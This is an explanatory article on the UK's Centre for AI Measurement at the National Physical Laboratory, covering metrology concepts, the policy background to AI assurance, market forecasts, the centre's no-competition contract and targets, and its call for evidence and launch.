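# The UK's Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory

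## What is the Centre for AI Measurement?

The Centre for AI Measurement is a British research centre that develops scientific methods for testing artificial intelligence systems. The UK government announced it on 29 January 2026 with £10.5 million of public money, as Horton reported in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a state-owned laboratory in Teddington, on the edge of London, runs the centre under a contract from April 2026 to March 2030. NPL officially launched it on 10 November 2026. Stacie Hoffmann heads the centre and also leads NPL's data science and AI department.

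The Centre aims for "more robust, repeatable and comparable" ways of assessing AI, according to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*. Suppose two companies each report that their medical chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly, but one company used exam questions and the other used questions from real patients. A hospital would learn very little from comparing the two figures. The Centre's staff are to work on what a test should measure, how uncertain its result is, and how well the result predicts a system's performance in practice.

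The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) hired NPL to run the Centre. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the official notice of the contract, lists tasks that amount to research, help for companies that develop testing products, and coordination. The Centre is not a regulator, and none of these tasks would let it keep an AI product off the market.

The Centre's approach comes from metrology, the science of measurement. Metrologists mostly measure physical quantities such as mass, length and time, and the Centre plans to apply their practices to AI.

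### From a shop scale to the kilogram

A national metrology institute keeps a country's measurement standards, the references against which everyone else ultimately checks their instruments. The UK's is NPL. Shoppers rely on it whenever they buy food by weight.

Before a greengrocer can sell a kilogram of apples, someone with legal authority, typically a weights and measures inspector, must have passed the scale as fit for trade, according to the UK government's *Weights and measures business guidance*. The inspector puts weights of known mass on the scale and checks that against the reading. But the inspector's weights could be wrong too, so the UK Parliament's *Weights and Measures Act 1985* sets out a hierarchy of checks above them.

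The inspector's weights are "working standards". The local council checks them against a more accurate set, its "local standards". Lancashire County Council says it does this once a year. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), a government regulator, checks the councils' local standards at its laboratories in Teddington, according to OPSS's *Weights and measures* (2022). For this it uses the government's "tertiary" standards. The Act requires the government to check the tertiary standards against "secondary" standards at least every two years, and the secondary standards against the UK's primary standards at least every five.

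For mass, the primary standard in the Act is a metal cylinder. NPL keeps the national kilogram, which is copy number 18 of the International Prototype of the Kilogram, a cylinder held in a vault in Sèvres, near Paris. The UK government's *Kilo redefinition presents strategic innovation opportunity* (2019) includes a photograph of NPL's copy under a glass dome. From 1889 the kilogram was defined as the mass of the French cylinder, so the greengrocer's scale was linked to that cylinder through a chain of comparisons.

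That changed on 20 May 2019, as Potgieter, Davidson and colleagues (2022), in *Disseminating from the Kibble Balance to Industry*, recount. The kilogram now depends on a fixed value of the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics that is the same everywhere. One way to get from that constant to an actual weight is the Kibble balance, which Bryan Kibble developed at NPL in the 1970s, according to NPL's *Supporting the definition and realisation of the kilogram*. It works in two steps. In the first, a current *I* runs through a coil in a magnetic field, and the force on the coil holds up the weight. In the second, the coil moves through the same field at a measured speed *v*, which generates a voltage *V*. The ratio of voltage to speed in the second step equals the ratio of force to current in the first, so

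*m* × *g* = *I* × *V* / *v*

where *m* is the mass and *g* the local strength of gravity. Scientists measure the current and voltage with quantum electrical standards, and this is where the Planck constant enters.

The top of the chain is therefore now a definition and a procedure rather than an object. Any sufficiently well-equipped laboratory can carry out the procedure, although Potgieter and colleagues write that in practice national laboratories currently work from a "consensus value" to which they contribute their results. This matters for a centre that wants to measure AI, because AI has no physical object that could serve as a standard.

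### The National Physical Laboratory

NPL was founded in 1900. Its counterparts abroad include the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States and the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt in Germany. In an interview for techUK's *Institutions of Innovation* (2024), NPL's chief digital officer, Sundeep Bhandari, described NPL as a public corporation with DSIT as its only shareholder. Part of DSIT's work moved in 2026 to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so the shareholder may have changed. Either way, the state owns NPL and funds the Centre, so when NPL describes itself as independent, it can only mean independent of the companies whose products it measures.

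Bhandari said that around 4,500 businesses use NPL each year. A further 74,000 organisations depend on it indirectly, through some 190 accredited calibration laboratories that take their references from NPL and its sister laboratories. NPL maintains the standards at the top of this chain and leaves others to check most individual instruments, such as scales and thermometers.

NPL's work on AI is closer to its traditional work on measurement than it may sound. Its position paper, *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, points out that such institutes have for years used data science and scientific computing to estimate uncertainties and compare results. Machine learning has also become part of how some measurements are made. A wearable device that screens for an irregular heartbeat, or a monitor that identifies pollen in the air, runs sensor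 data through a trained model to produce its result. Anyone who wants to know how far to trust that result has to examine the model as well as the sensor.

NPL joined European research projects on both of those problems, and on AI that reads mammograms and heart traces. It led the writing of a ten-year research roadmap on AI and machine learning for the European metrology network for mathematics and statistics. It also became a founding partner of the AI Standards Hub, which it runs with the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. By the time the government wanted a centre for AI measurement, a department at NPL was already doing some of the work.

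### The vocabulary of measurement

Metrologists around the world use the definitions in the JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012). A few of its terms matter for the Centre.

The **measurand** is the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine, defined precisely enough for others to measure the same thing. "The mass of this weight" isn't quite precise enough, because metal surfaces take up small amounts of gas and moisture from the air and lose them in a vacuum. Potgieter and colleagues therefore have to apply a correction whenever a weight moves between air and vacuum. "The mass of this weight in vacuum" is at least a much better measurand.

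**Measurement uncertainty** is a stated figure for how widely the values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand are spread. In the NPL handbook by Bell, *A Beginner's Guide to Uncertainty of Measurement*, a result is complete only when such a statement comes with it. The uncertainty can come from the instrument, the object, the surroundings or the person doing the measuring, and metrologists combine the contributions by a simple rule: if they are independent, their squares add. Say an inspector's one-kilogram weight contributes 0.6 grams of uncertainty, and the scatter in the scale's readings contributes 0.8 grams. The combined figure is

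√(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0 gram

To get a range that very probably contains the true value, metrologists multiply this by a coverage factor (IAS 2022, an accreditation body's glossary). They usually use 2, which gives about 95% probability when the errors follow a bell curve. The inspector would then report the result as plus or minus 2 grams. This uncertainty describes how far off the reading could plausibly be, given what the inspector knows, whereas the error is how far off it actually is.

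**Traceability** is an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations that links a result to an agreed reference. To calibrate something is to compare it with a reference of known value and record the difference. The chain from the greengrocer's scale to the national kilogram is an example. Each calibration adds some uncertainty, so the total normally grows between the national kilogram and the shop. This is partly why Potgieter and colleagues want a shorter chain for the new kilogram, with fewer weighings between the Kibble balance and the customer. A traceable result can still be rough, but it can be compared with other results that share the same stable reference, as Eurachem's *Introduction to Metrology* explains.

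**Repeatability** is agreement between results under the same conditions. To demonstrate this, Potgieter and colleagues compared a 200-gram tungsten weight with a steel one in a vacuum chamber for fourteen days, let the air back in, pumped it out again and compared the weights for ten more days. The difference in mass at the start of the second run matched the difference at the end of the first to within the weighing uncertainty of one microgram, or one part in 200 million.

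**Reproducibility** is agreement under changed conditions, for example in another laboratory with other equipment and staff. It is harder to achieve than repeatability. A balance with a hidden fault may give the same wrong answer every day, so its results are repeatable, but they are not reproducible if another laboratory weighs the same object and gets a different answer.

### Assurance, testing, certification and accreditation

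The government set up the Centre to improve AI assurance, rather than for the sake of metrology, and it is part of a government scheme called the AI Assurance Innovation Fund. **AI assurance** means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system can be trusted for its purpose. NPL's announcement of the Centre defined it more loosely as identifying and mitigating risks before they reach businesses or the public, which includes fixing problems as well as finding them.

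A company can assess its own AI system, and a hospital or bank can assess a system it is thinking of buying. **Third-party assurance** is assessment by a firm that neither built nor uses the system. The government wants a domestic market in these services. Firms in that market need test methods that their customers have reason to trust, and the Centre is meant to help develop them.

Three activities are easy to run together here, and the greengrocer's scale can keep them apart:

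- **Testing** is what the inspector does with the weights. It produces a finding, for instance that the scale reads 3 grams too high at one kilogram.
- **Certification** attests that a product, process, system or person meets a standard. When the inspector decides that 3 grams is within the legal limit and passes the scale as fit for trade, that decision plays this role.
- **Accreditation** attests that a testing or certifying body is competent. Lancashire's weights and measures laboratory holds accreditation for mass from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). UKAS has never looked at the greengrocer's scale. It has looked at the laboratory whose weights the inspector relies on.

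The word "certificate" can mislead. An accredited laboratory, such as the one described in the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *UKAS accredited mass calibration service*, returns each weight with a "calibration certificate". This document reports the result of a comparison, so it is closer to a test report than to certification.

The same layers exist for AI. In January 2026 UKAS granted BSI an accreditation for the certification of AI, according to the testing trade association BMTA. The accreditation is a judgement about BSI's competence, not about the quality of any particular AI system. In its position paper, NPL says that the ongoing conformity assessment of AI algorithms (checking whether they meet set requirements) is probably outside the remit of a metrology institute, and leaves it to regulators or specialist organisations. The Centre is therefore unlikely to certify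 AI systems such as chatbots.

### Two meanings of "standard"

On the day of the announcement, the UK government's progress report *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) credited the Centre and related measures with helping to create "global standards for testing, verification and validation". The technology news site ITPro described the aim as "scientifically rigorous standards for AI models" in *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*. Both phrases are ambiguous because "standard" has two separate meanings in this field.

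A **measurement standard** is a reference object, quantity or dataset against which other measurements are compared, such as the national kilogram or the inspector's weights. A **technical standard** is a published document of agreed requirements or methods, such as those of BSI or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Lancashire's laboratory uses both every day. Its working standards are pieces of metal, which it compares under procedures that conform to a technical standard, ISO 17025.

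NPL's core job is to maintain measurement standards. Technical standards are written by committees at bodies such as BSI and ISO, where NPL's scientists contribute expertise but do not have the final say. Bhandari described measurement standards, and the research that precedes formal standardisation, as fundamental to the standards process, since it is hard to write a sensible requirement for something nobody can measure consistently. For AI, a measurement standard might be a reference dataset of carefully checked examples that different laboratories could use to test the same system. NPL's position paper proposes that metrology institutes supply such datasets.

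The contract notice describes a more modest role than the press coverage does. The work listed is testing tools, research on good practice and performance measures, support for industry and knowledge sharing, and the word "standard" does not appear in the description. DSIT did not hire the Centre to write rules for AI models, although many readers would take "standards for AI models" to mean such rules. The Centre's research may well still end up in an ISO document or a reference dataset.

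## Why did the UK government decide to fund it?

The government wants British organisations to adopt AI faster, and ministers think many hold back because they can't tell which AI systems to trust. Independent testers could help, but officials found that the market for such tests was young, with few agreed methods and no easy way for customers to recognise a good provider. The Centre is one of several attempts to fix these problems.

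### From the 2021 roadmap to the AI Opportunities Action Plan

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that later became a unit of DSIT, made the basic argument in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (December 2021). CDEI argued that an organisation thinking of buying an AI system needs reliable evidence about whether the system is trustworthy, and needs someone to explain that evidence in a form it can use. Otherwise it may trust a bad system or turn down a good one. Auditors solve much the same problem for company accounts, and CDEI wanted a similar industry to develop for AI.

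CDEI also expected AI assurance to become a significant industry, as cyber security had. The UK's cyber security industry employed 43,000 people in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy. CDEI listed NPL, UKAS and BSI among the bodies that had drawn up a joint plan for standards, measurement and accreditation in new technologies, but it did not propose a measurement centre.

Three years later, the government tried to find out how big the market was. For DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the consultancy Frontier Economics studied the market, while other contractors surveyed 1,347 business leaders, interviewed 30 and ran focus groups with 35 members of the public. DSIT concluded that demand was low because many potential customers didn't understand the risks of AI or what assurance could do about them. It also concluded that supply was low because outside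 firms struggled to get access to AI models and nobody checked whether the firms' tools were any good. DSIT promised a roadmap for third-party assurance by the end of 2024.

The entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the prime minister, and the UK government published it in January 2025. Recommendation 29 of 50 was to "support the AI assurance ecosystem to increase trust and adoption". Ministers were to invest significantly in new assurance tools, partly through a grants programme at the government's AI Security Institute (AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute), and to build government-backed tools that "assess whether AI systems perform as claimed and work as intended". Such assessment is close to what a metrology institute does, although the recommendation mentions neither NPL nor measurement.

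The UK government replied "Agree". It said it would seek more money for the AISI grants, continue DSIT's existing work on assurance and explore other ways to grow the market. It made no specific promise about building tools. The assurance roadmap appeared on 3 September 2025, about eight months late.

### The four barriers

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) attributes the market's problems to four barriers: quality, skills, access to information and innovation.

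Quality matters most for the Centre. A hospital that wants an outside firm to check its chatbot has many to choose from, but may struggle to compare their services. *Ensuring Trustworthy AI*, a review by the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, describes services ranging from light-touch advice to a check of the system's whole life cycle. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed by 2025, but none were issued by a UKAS-accredited organisation. Technical standards were still in development, so it was unclear what requirements an AI system, or the firm testing it, should meet.

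Some tools may even do damage. The government's evidence is a report by a research group, the World Privacy Forum, but the government has described the report's finding in two different ways. In 2024 DSIT wrote that some 38% of the AI governance tools the group had assessed "mention, recommend, or incorporate" problematic metrics that could cause harm. In the 2025 roadmap, the government wrote that as much as 38% of AI governance tools "may utilise" such metrics. The finding is weaker than the roadmap suggests, because mentioning a bad metric is different from using one, and the tools the group assessed may not be typical of the market. It is still worrying, because organisations normally turn to such tools to reduce their risks.

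Assurance firms told the government that they couldn't find enough people who understood all of machine learning, law, governance and standards. Small firms found hiring hardest. The Alan Turing Institute studied auditing, one kind of assurance work, and found that firms mostly trained their own auditors because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use.

An outside tester may need to see a model's training data, documentation or inner workings, but companies may refuse to share them in order to protect commercial secrets, or because they don't realise that their system is risky. Some worry that handing over more than necessary would create a security problem. AI developers are the biggest group of assurance suppliers in the UK, and DSIT suggested in 2024 that this may be because they already have the access that others lack.

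AI changes quickly, and the methods for testing it have to keep up. The government thought innovation in these methods was held back because the UK had few places where developers, testers and academics could research AI assurance together, and because there was little commercial incentive to pay for that research.

Much of the evidence on skills and access comes from assurance firms, which would benefit from more public funding and more cooperative clients. They may well be right, but the roadmap gives no figures for how many audits failed or never happened for lack of staff or access. The Centre can help with quality and innovation but much less with access, since a firm can't use even an excellent test if its client won't give it access to the model.

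### Three routes to quality

The government considered three ways to help customers tell good assurance firms from bad ones. It could build a profession, with certificates or a register for qualified individuals. It could have firms' processes certified, so that a firm's method of auditing for bias, for example, would carry a quality mark. Or it could encourage accreditation, where UKAS assesses the competence of a whole firm. Certifying AI products themselves was out of scope.

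The government chose to focus on the profession, at least for the near term. BCS, the professional body for IT, was already calling for a register of AI assurance professionals, and the UK Cyber Security Council was a model to follow. A firm could show customers that its staff were qualified, and people considering the career would know which qualifications were worth having. The government thought an official professional body would be premature, so it asked a consortium to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills required.

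The lack of mature technical standards was a strong reason not to certify processes, since a certifier needs a standard to check them against. Standards for performance testing, bias audits and risk assessment existed, but many were new and few firms had adopted them. The government feared that certificates based on them would give a false impression of consensus and discourage firms from updating their methods as the field improved. Assurance firms also tend to combine several processes differently for each client, which makes it hard to say what a certificate would cover.

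Delay and expense were also objections. Approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, took six months to a year on average. Many firms in a 2021 survey had stayed out because of the expense.

Accreditation had the same problem with standards, because UKAS also needs requirements to assess a firm against. At the time, it was piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage their AI work. A company could meet that standard without anyone outside the company having measured how often its chatbot gives wrong answers.

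### The case for measurement research

By choosing to develop a profession, the government could start before the standards were ready, but qualified people still need agreed tests to carry out. Suppose two assessors check the same recruitment tool for bias. Of the 100 men and 100 women who applied, 50 men and 25 women are qualified, and the tool selects exactly those 75 people. One assessor compares the share of all applicants selected, finds 50% for men and 25% for women, and reports a large bias. The other compares the share of *qualified* applicants selected, finds 100% for both, and reports no bias. Both measured correctly, but they measured different quantities, and training will not make their results agree until someone establishes which one the client wanted.

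CDEI had used bias as its example in 2021. Academics had proposed many definitions of bias and software companies had built tools around them, so practitioners found it hard to understand "what exactly is being measured". CDEI wanted standards bodies to settle on a smaller number of well-defined measures.

CDEI also recommended starting with technical standards for measurement (which it called "measurement standards", a term metrologists use differently) and for management processes. It doubted that people would ever agree on how good every AI system must be, because acceptable risk depends on the use. A medical device, for example, needs much stricter checks than a chatbot that recommends films. Agreeing on how to measure performance is easier, and has to happen before pass marks can be set. Without agreed standards, it wrote, AI "auditing" was closer to advice and relied heavily on the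 auditor's judgement.

Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* gave four reasons why that market was smaller than it could be: some parties know more than others, the benefits of assurance spill over to people who don't pay for it, the future of the AI market is uncertain, and firms fail to coordinate. Spillovers and coordination seem especially relevant to test methods. A company that spends a million pounds working out how to measure a chatbot's reliability can't easily stop its competitors from using the method. Yet the method is most valuable if they do use it, because only then can customers compare results. So a private firm has little reason to develop a common method and still less to give it away. One of the report's five suggested remedies was support for research and development.

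I think this is the best argument for the Centre, and it doesn't depend on how large the market becomes.

The government's main response on innovation was the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which it announced in the roadmap. The fund was for new ways to identify and address the risks of highly capable AI systems. Officials thought AI able to match people at most cognitive tasks was increasingly likely to arrive soon, and that outside firms knew too little about how developers built such systems to prepare for it. They also noted that AISI focuses on security risks from advanced AI rather than assurance across the economy, and that Singapore had launched its own pilot. DSIT's previous grant scheme, a competition for ways to audit AI for bias, had awarded just over £500,000 to four teams.

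Ministers described the fund slightly differently in their statement to MPs and peers, recorded in the UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025). They said it would focus on the eight sectors of the government's industrial strategy. That sounds more like help for ordinary business uses of AI than preparation for machines that rival people, though a fund could do both.

The roadmap contains no plan for a measurement centre, but NPL was already working with DSIT. In 2024 it was helping to develop a guide to the terms that different countries use for responsible AI. Find a Tender (2025), the government's register of public contracts, shows that DSIT hired NPL in August 2025, two weeks before the roadmap came out, for £67,472 of research "to enable widespread AI adoption". That work may have helped prepare for the Centre. By January 2026 NPL was calling the Centre "a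 cornerstone" of the fund. The Centre's £10.5 million was nearly as much as the fund's announced total.

### How big is the market?

Frontier counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK, with 12,572 employees. They contributed £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA), the value of their output minus the value of the goods and services used to produce it. The UK market was bigger relative to the size of its economy than those of the United States, Germany and France. The roadmap dates the £1.01 billion to 2024. But Contracts Finder (2023), another government register, shows that Frontier's contract ran from November 2023 to March 2024, so the figures describe the market in early 2024 at the latest.

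Most of these firms aren't the independent testers that the government wants to encourage. They include 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms that sell assurance among other things, and 33 companies that use AI and do the assurance work in-house. Only 84 specialise in assurance, and they account for £0.36 billion of the total. The roadmap's foreword gives 524 firms and its introduction gives 161. Both figures apparently come from the 2024 study, but the roadmap doesn't explain the difference.

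In 2024, Frontier estimated that the market could grow from £1.01 billion that year to £6.53 billion by 2035, or about 18% a year. It assumed that growth would continue at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the existing barriers remained. The UK government's press release *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade* presented this growth as something that ensuring trust would "unlock", although Frontier expected it to happen more or less regardless.

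In the 2025 roadmap, the figure became "over £18.8 billion" by 2035, almost three times as much, with growth of about 30% a year. The government gave no method or source for it in the roadmap or the statement to Parliament, but made it conditional on the UK overcoming the barriers to widespread AI adoption. The gap is therefore most likely because £6.53 billion is a forecast with those barriers in place and £18.8 billion is a forecast without them. The higher number may come from a more optimistic scenario in Frontier's full assessment, which DSIT published as an annex to its 2024 study, or from later work.

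The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, had published a similar number using a different method. Its *AI assurance market could generate over £18bn a year* estimates revenue in 2030, based on British firms winning about 8.5% of a global market worth $276 billion. The two numbers could easily be similar by coincidence.

| Forecast | What it counts | Year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6.53 billion | GVA | 2035 | Recent growth continues and many barriers remain |
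| £18.8 billion | GVA | 2035 | The UK overcomes barriers to AI adoption |
| Over £18 billion | Revenue | 2030 | UK firms win about 8.5% of the world market |

The forecast of £18.8 billion for AI assurance isn't absurd, but it depends on a lasting boom in AI. It would make assurance larger than the UK's entire AI sector was in 2024, when the sector's GVA was £11.8 billion, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*. If assurance stayed the same size relative to the sector, the sector would have to grow to about £220 billion, doubling just over four times in eleven years. It doubled between 2023 and 2024 alone. The £18.8 billion figure has circulated widely, and in June 2026 Computer Weekly quoted it as a forecast for the AI market as a whole, which must be a mistake.

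### Does better assurance speed up adoption?

By January 2026 the UK government was calling safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth". The £18.8 billion forecast can't support that claim, because it assumes that AI adoption will rise and estimates the effect on assurance. To support it, the government needs evidence that better assurance makes organisations adopt more AI.

There is some evidence that a lack of assurance slows AI adoption, mostly from areas where mistakes have serious consequences. techUK's *Growing the UK’s AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026) reports that researchers at Imperial College London and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, drawing partly on interviews, identified a lack of assurance capacity as a critical barrier to adoption in that sector. A lack of assurance could also slow adoption by making AI harder to insure. CSIS's *The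 Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers struggle to set a price because they can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. A company that can't insure an AI system may decide not to use it, and a credible independent test could change that.

The evidence from the wider economy is thinner. Only 44% of the business leaders in DSIT's survey felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing UK regulations. That suggests a use for assurance, but it doesn't show how many leaders had put off using AI as a result. Frontier Economics found that most customers bought assurance to protect their reputations. Its earlier modelling, in *AI regulation*, found that consumer trust had the "potential" to bring economic benefits, but did not observe those benefits.

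None of this work compares the adoption of AI systems that had good assurance with that of similar systems that didn't. The UK AI sector's revenue rose by 68% between 2023 and 2024, even though the assurance market had all the defects that the government complained of. Poor assurance clearly didn't stop adoption, though it may have slowed it. Companies also have other reasons to hesitate. *The Adoption Decade* (2026), by the business lobby group CBI and the consultancy Oliver Wyman, lists infrastructure, skills and clear rules alongside confidence as things that firms need before they can use AI at scale.

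Participants in the focus groups wanted someone other than the developer to check AI systems, which favours third-party assurance. But they mostly didn't want the details, except for high-risk uses, and they judged technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and quality marks. If the public responds to the mark rather than to the testing behind it, a mark based on poor testing might raise adoption as much as one based on good testing, at least until something goes wrong. CDEI warned in 2021 that companies could buy assurance selectively to improve their image, which it called "ethics washing".

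Good measurement will also sometimes reduce adoption. If the Centre's methods show that a popular medical chatbot is unreliable, hospitals should use it less, and the Centre will have done its job. CDEI's original aim was justified trust, where people rely on trustworthy systems and avoid untrustworthy ones. That is a much stronger reason to improve tests than increasing AI adoption.

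## What was the Centre hired to do, and what has it done so far?

DSIT hired NPL to research how to test AI, help firms improve their testing products and bring together people in the field. The contract is worth £10.5 million over four years. By its official launch in November 2026, just over seven months into the contract, the Centre had asked outsiders which problems to work on and drawn up a first programme.

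### A contract without competition

DSIT awarded NPL the contract without a competition. On the morning of 7 January 2026, it published a transparency notice, which tells other suppliers that a public body intends to award a contract directly. It published the award notice 31 minutes later. This began a standstill period of eight working days, during which rivals could challenge the decision before the contract was signed. DSIT and NPL signed on 21 January, and the government announced the Centre on 29 January.

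Public bodies normally have to invite bids for a contract of this size. DSIT relied on an exception for cases with an "absence of competition for technical reasons" and no reasonable alternative. It didn't explain the technical reasons in the notices. The obvious one is that the UK has only one national metrology institute, which is a good reason if the job is to apply metrology to AI. It's a weaker reason for some of the individual tasks. Universities, the Alan Turing Institute and private firms also develop tests for AI, and some could presumably have bid to run a research programme or a network.

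DSIT was also NPL's only shareholder, so it was giving work to a company it owned. DSIT recorded that it had prepared a conflicts assessment, which is routine in public procurement, but the notices don't include its contents.

### The four tasks

The contract notice from DSIT describes the work in four short items, which leave NPL a lot of freedom.

NPL must set up a "centre of excellence" to enable and accelerate the creation of new tools for testing AI. Such a tool might be software that puts thousands of questions to a chatbot and marks the answers. Under this wording, NPL doesn't have to write the software itself and could instead supply things that toolmakers lack, such as carefully checked test questions or an agreed way to calculate the uncertainty of a score.

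NPL must also run a research programme on good practice, evaluation and performance measures. A performance measure is the quantity that a test reports. The two assessors who disagreed about the recruitment tool had chosen different measures, and research could help establish which measure suits which purpose. Good practice covers how to carry out the test. For example, a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so testers need to know how often to repeat the question.

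DSIT asked for this research to focus on "highly capable AI systems", a phrase it did not define or use for any of the other tasks. Judging by the government's 2025 roadmap, the phrase probably means the most advanced general-purpose models and their successors. These are hard to measure because they can do thousands of jobs, including some that their testers never thought of. A system that only reads mammograms is easier to measure, since doctors can usually establish whether its answer was right. The European projects that NPL joined before 2026 mostly concerned AI with a single job.

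The third item is to help industry with "developing, validating and verifying" new assurance products and services. Suppose a start-up sells software that spots false statements by medical chatbots, and advertises that it catches 95% of them. To verify the product, NPL could run it on statements already known to be true or false and see whether it catches 95% of the false ones. To validate it, NPL would have to find out whether 95% is good enough for a hospital, where the missed 5% might include the most dangerous errors. Testing the tools that test AI is close to NPL's traditional role, which resembles checking the weights that inspectors use to test shop scales.

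It would also help customers who can't tell good assurance firms from bad ones, but only if they hear about the failures. A start-up whose software catches only 70% of false statements has a strong incentive not to disclose this. The notice doesn't say whether NPL would publish such a result.

Finally, NPL must coordinate knowledge sharing among assurance firms, AI measurement scientists and international partners. This is probably the easiest task to show progress on, because it consists largely of meetings and networks. It could still be valuable in a market where firms have little reason to develop common methods on their own.

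The Centre has no authority to issue technical standards or regulate anyone, so it can influence AI companies only if testers, customers, regulators or standards committees choose to use its methods. In January, ITPro quoted NPL's chief executive, Peter Thompson, as wanting the Centre to become "an independent national resource" that supports economic growth and national security, but neither goal appears in the contract description.

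### The published targets

The notice also sets minimum targets, on which NPL must report every 12 months.

| What NPL must deliver | Published target | Minimum over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Research outputs | 3 or more a year | 12 |
| Collaborative research projects or industry engagement events | 3 or more in total | 3 |
| Events or external engagements | 3 or more a year | 12 |
| Training or outreach events for schools, small firms or communities | "must exceed 3 or more" | 3 or 4, if the target covers the whole contract |

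These are low targets for £10.5 million, and NPL should be able to meet them easily. The minimum of 12 research outputs would cost £875,000 each, although that figure overstates the price because the money also pays for other work. NPL could meet the second target by holding three industry events, without any collaborative projects.

None of the targets counts new testing tools, although speeding up their creation is the first task in the contract. Nor does any target depend on whether other people use the Centre's methods. The yearly figures alone therefore measure NPL's activity but give very little evidence of whether its methods work. DSIT may have had good reasons for this, since nobody can promise that research will lead to a useful tool, and a quota might encourage NPL to produce bad ones. The full contract may also contain stricter requirements.

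### Where the fund's money goes

ITPro described the Centre as part of the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. If so, NPL's contract takes up about 95% of the fund before value added tax (VAT) and leaves £500,000 for everything else. With VAT, the contract comes to £12.6 million, more than the whole fund, so the government either left VAT out of the £11 million or found extra money.

The answer matters to assurance firms because the UK government promised in its roadmap to open the fund for applications in spring 2026. A round worth £500,000 would have been about the size of DSIT's earlier competition for bias audits, which supported four teams. A much bigger round would have needed new money or a share of the Centre's budget.

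The Centre may pass on some of its money. NPL said in January that it would support firms in piloting assurance tools, and in the programme it published for the November launch, it promised information about "future funding and support opportunities". That could mean grants, but "support" could also mean time with NPL's scientists or help with a trial.

Ten grants of £100,000 a year would take nearly 40% of the budget. They would also mostly help firms develop products to sell, and the case for public money is weaker there than for shared test methods. Grants might still be worthwhile if the firms agreed to try out the Centre's methods on real systems and publish the results.

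### The end of DSIT

On 21 July 2026, less than four months after the work began, the government announced that it would scrap DSIT, the department that signed the contract, and divide up its functions (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026). This was part of a wider reorganisation by a new prime minister.

According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, and the Department for Business and Trade became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). DBIST took over science and innovation, according to Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, written for the professional body BCS. Kanishka Narayan became minister of state for AI and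 gained a seat at cabinet meetings.

The Centre could plausibly have gone to either department, since it does scientific work on AI for largely economic reasons. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet mentions neither the Centre nor NPL. Seven weeks later, it was still unsettled where some of DSIT's functions would go, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026). But by then the government had told a parliamentary committee that the business department kept part of AI policy, including growth and innovation.

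DBIST very probably oversees the Centre now. The best clue is the launch programme, which lists the government's keynote speaker as Catherine Page, a deputy director at DBIST who leads on AI adoption across the economy and the growth of the UK's AI sector. DBIST probably owns NPL as well, since it is responsible for science.

NPL already had a signed contract until 2030, so the change may have made little difference to its scientists. But the Centre and AISI, which used to answer to the same department, now answer to different ones. Both have reason to develop tests for highly capable AI, so they will have to work across departments to avoid duplicating each other's work. They are at least in contact. Oliver Jones, a deputy director at AISI, was listed in the launch programme as a member of the panel on measurement science.

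### The call for evidence

In early September 2026 the Centre opened a call for evidence to help it decide which testing problems to address first. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026), a blog post encouraging people to respond, outlined the questions, which covered what people could not yet test, what stood in the way and where public support would add value. Respondents could also describe their own organisation's needs. The call closed on 9 October.

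The Centre wanted to hear from organisations that buy or use AI as well as from developers, assurance firms, researchers, regulators and standards bodies. Users may know about problems that testers overlook. Crick pointed out that a test may show how a system performed on one dataset, but the user needs to know how far the result applies to other data, ways of working and levels of human oversight.

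Oversight alone can make a large difference. Suppose two hospitals use the same medical chatbot, which gives a wrong answer 5% of the time. In one hospital, a nurse reads every answer and catches four out of five mistakes, so 1% of patients receive a wrong answer. The other sends the answers straight to patients, so 5% receive a wrong one. A test of the chatbot alone would show a 5% error rate for both hospitals.

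The call focused on technical methods, measures and tools, and on the facilities needed for testing, which suits NPL's expertise. By contrast, DSIT's 2024 survey of business leaders dealt more with attitudes to assurance than with missing measurements.

How useful the answers are depends on who responded. Firms that hope for public support have a strong incentive to explain where it would help. A small business that has never tested its AI system may not have heard of the call. Crick noticed that the questionnaire's list of sectors had no separate entry for the creative industries, media, sport, or culture and heritage, so people from those fields had to choose "Other". The responses should be useful for finding problems that the Centre might otherwise miss, but a poor guide to how common each problem is.

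The call opened five months into the contract and closed only a month before the launch, where NPL planned to present its "initial programme of work". NPL could have used the responses to adjust that programme, but it probably had too little time to base the programme on them.

### The launch and the programme

The launch took place at NPL's site in Teddington on 10 November, and more people wanted to attend than there were places. NPL planned an afternoon of talks and panels, with a video address by Narayan and a 20-minute session on the Centre's mission, scope and strategy.

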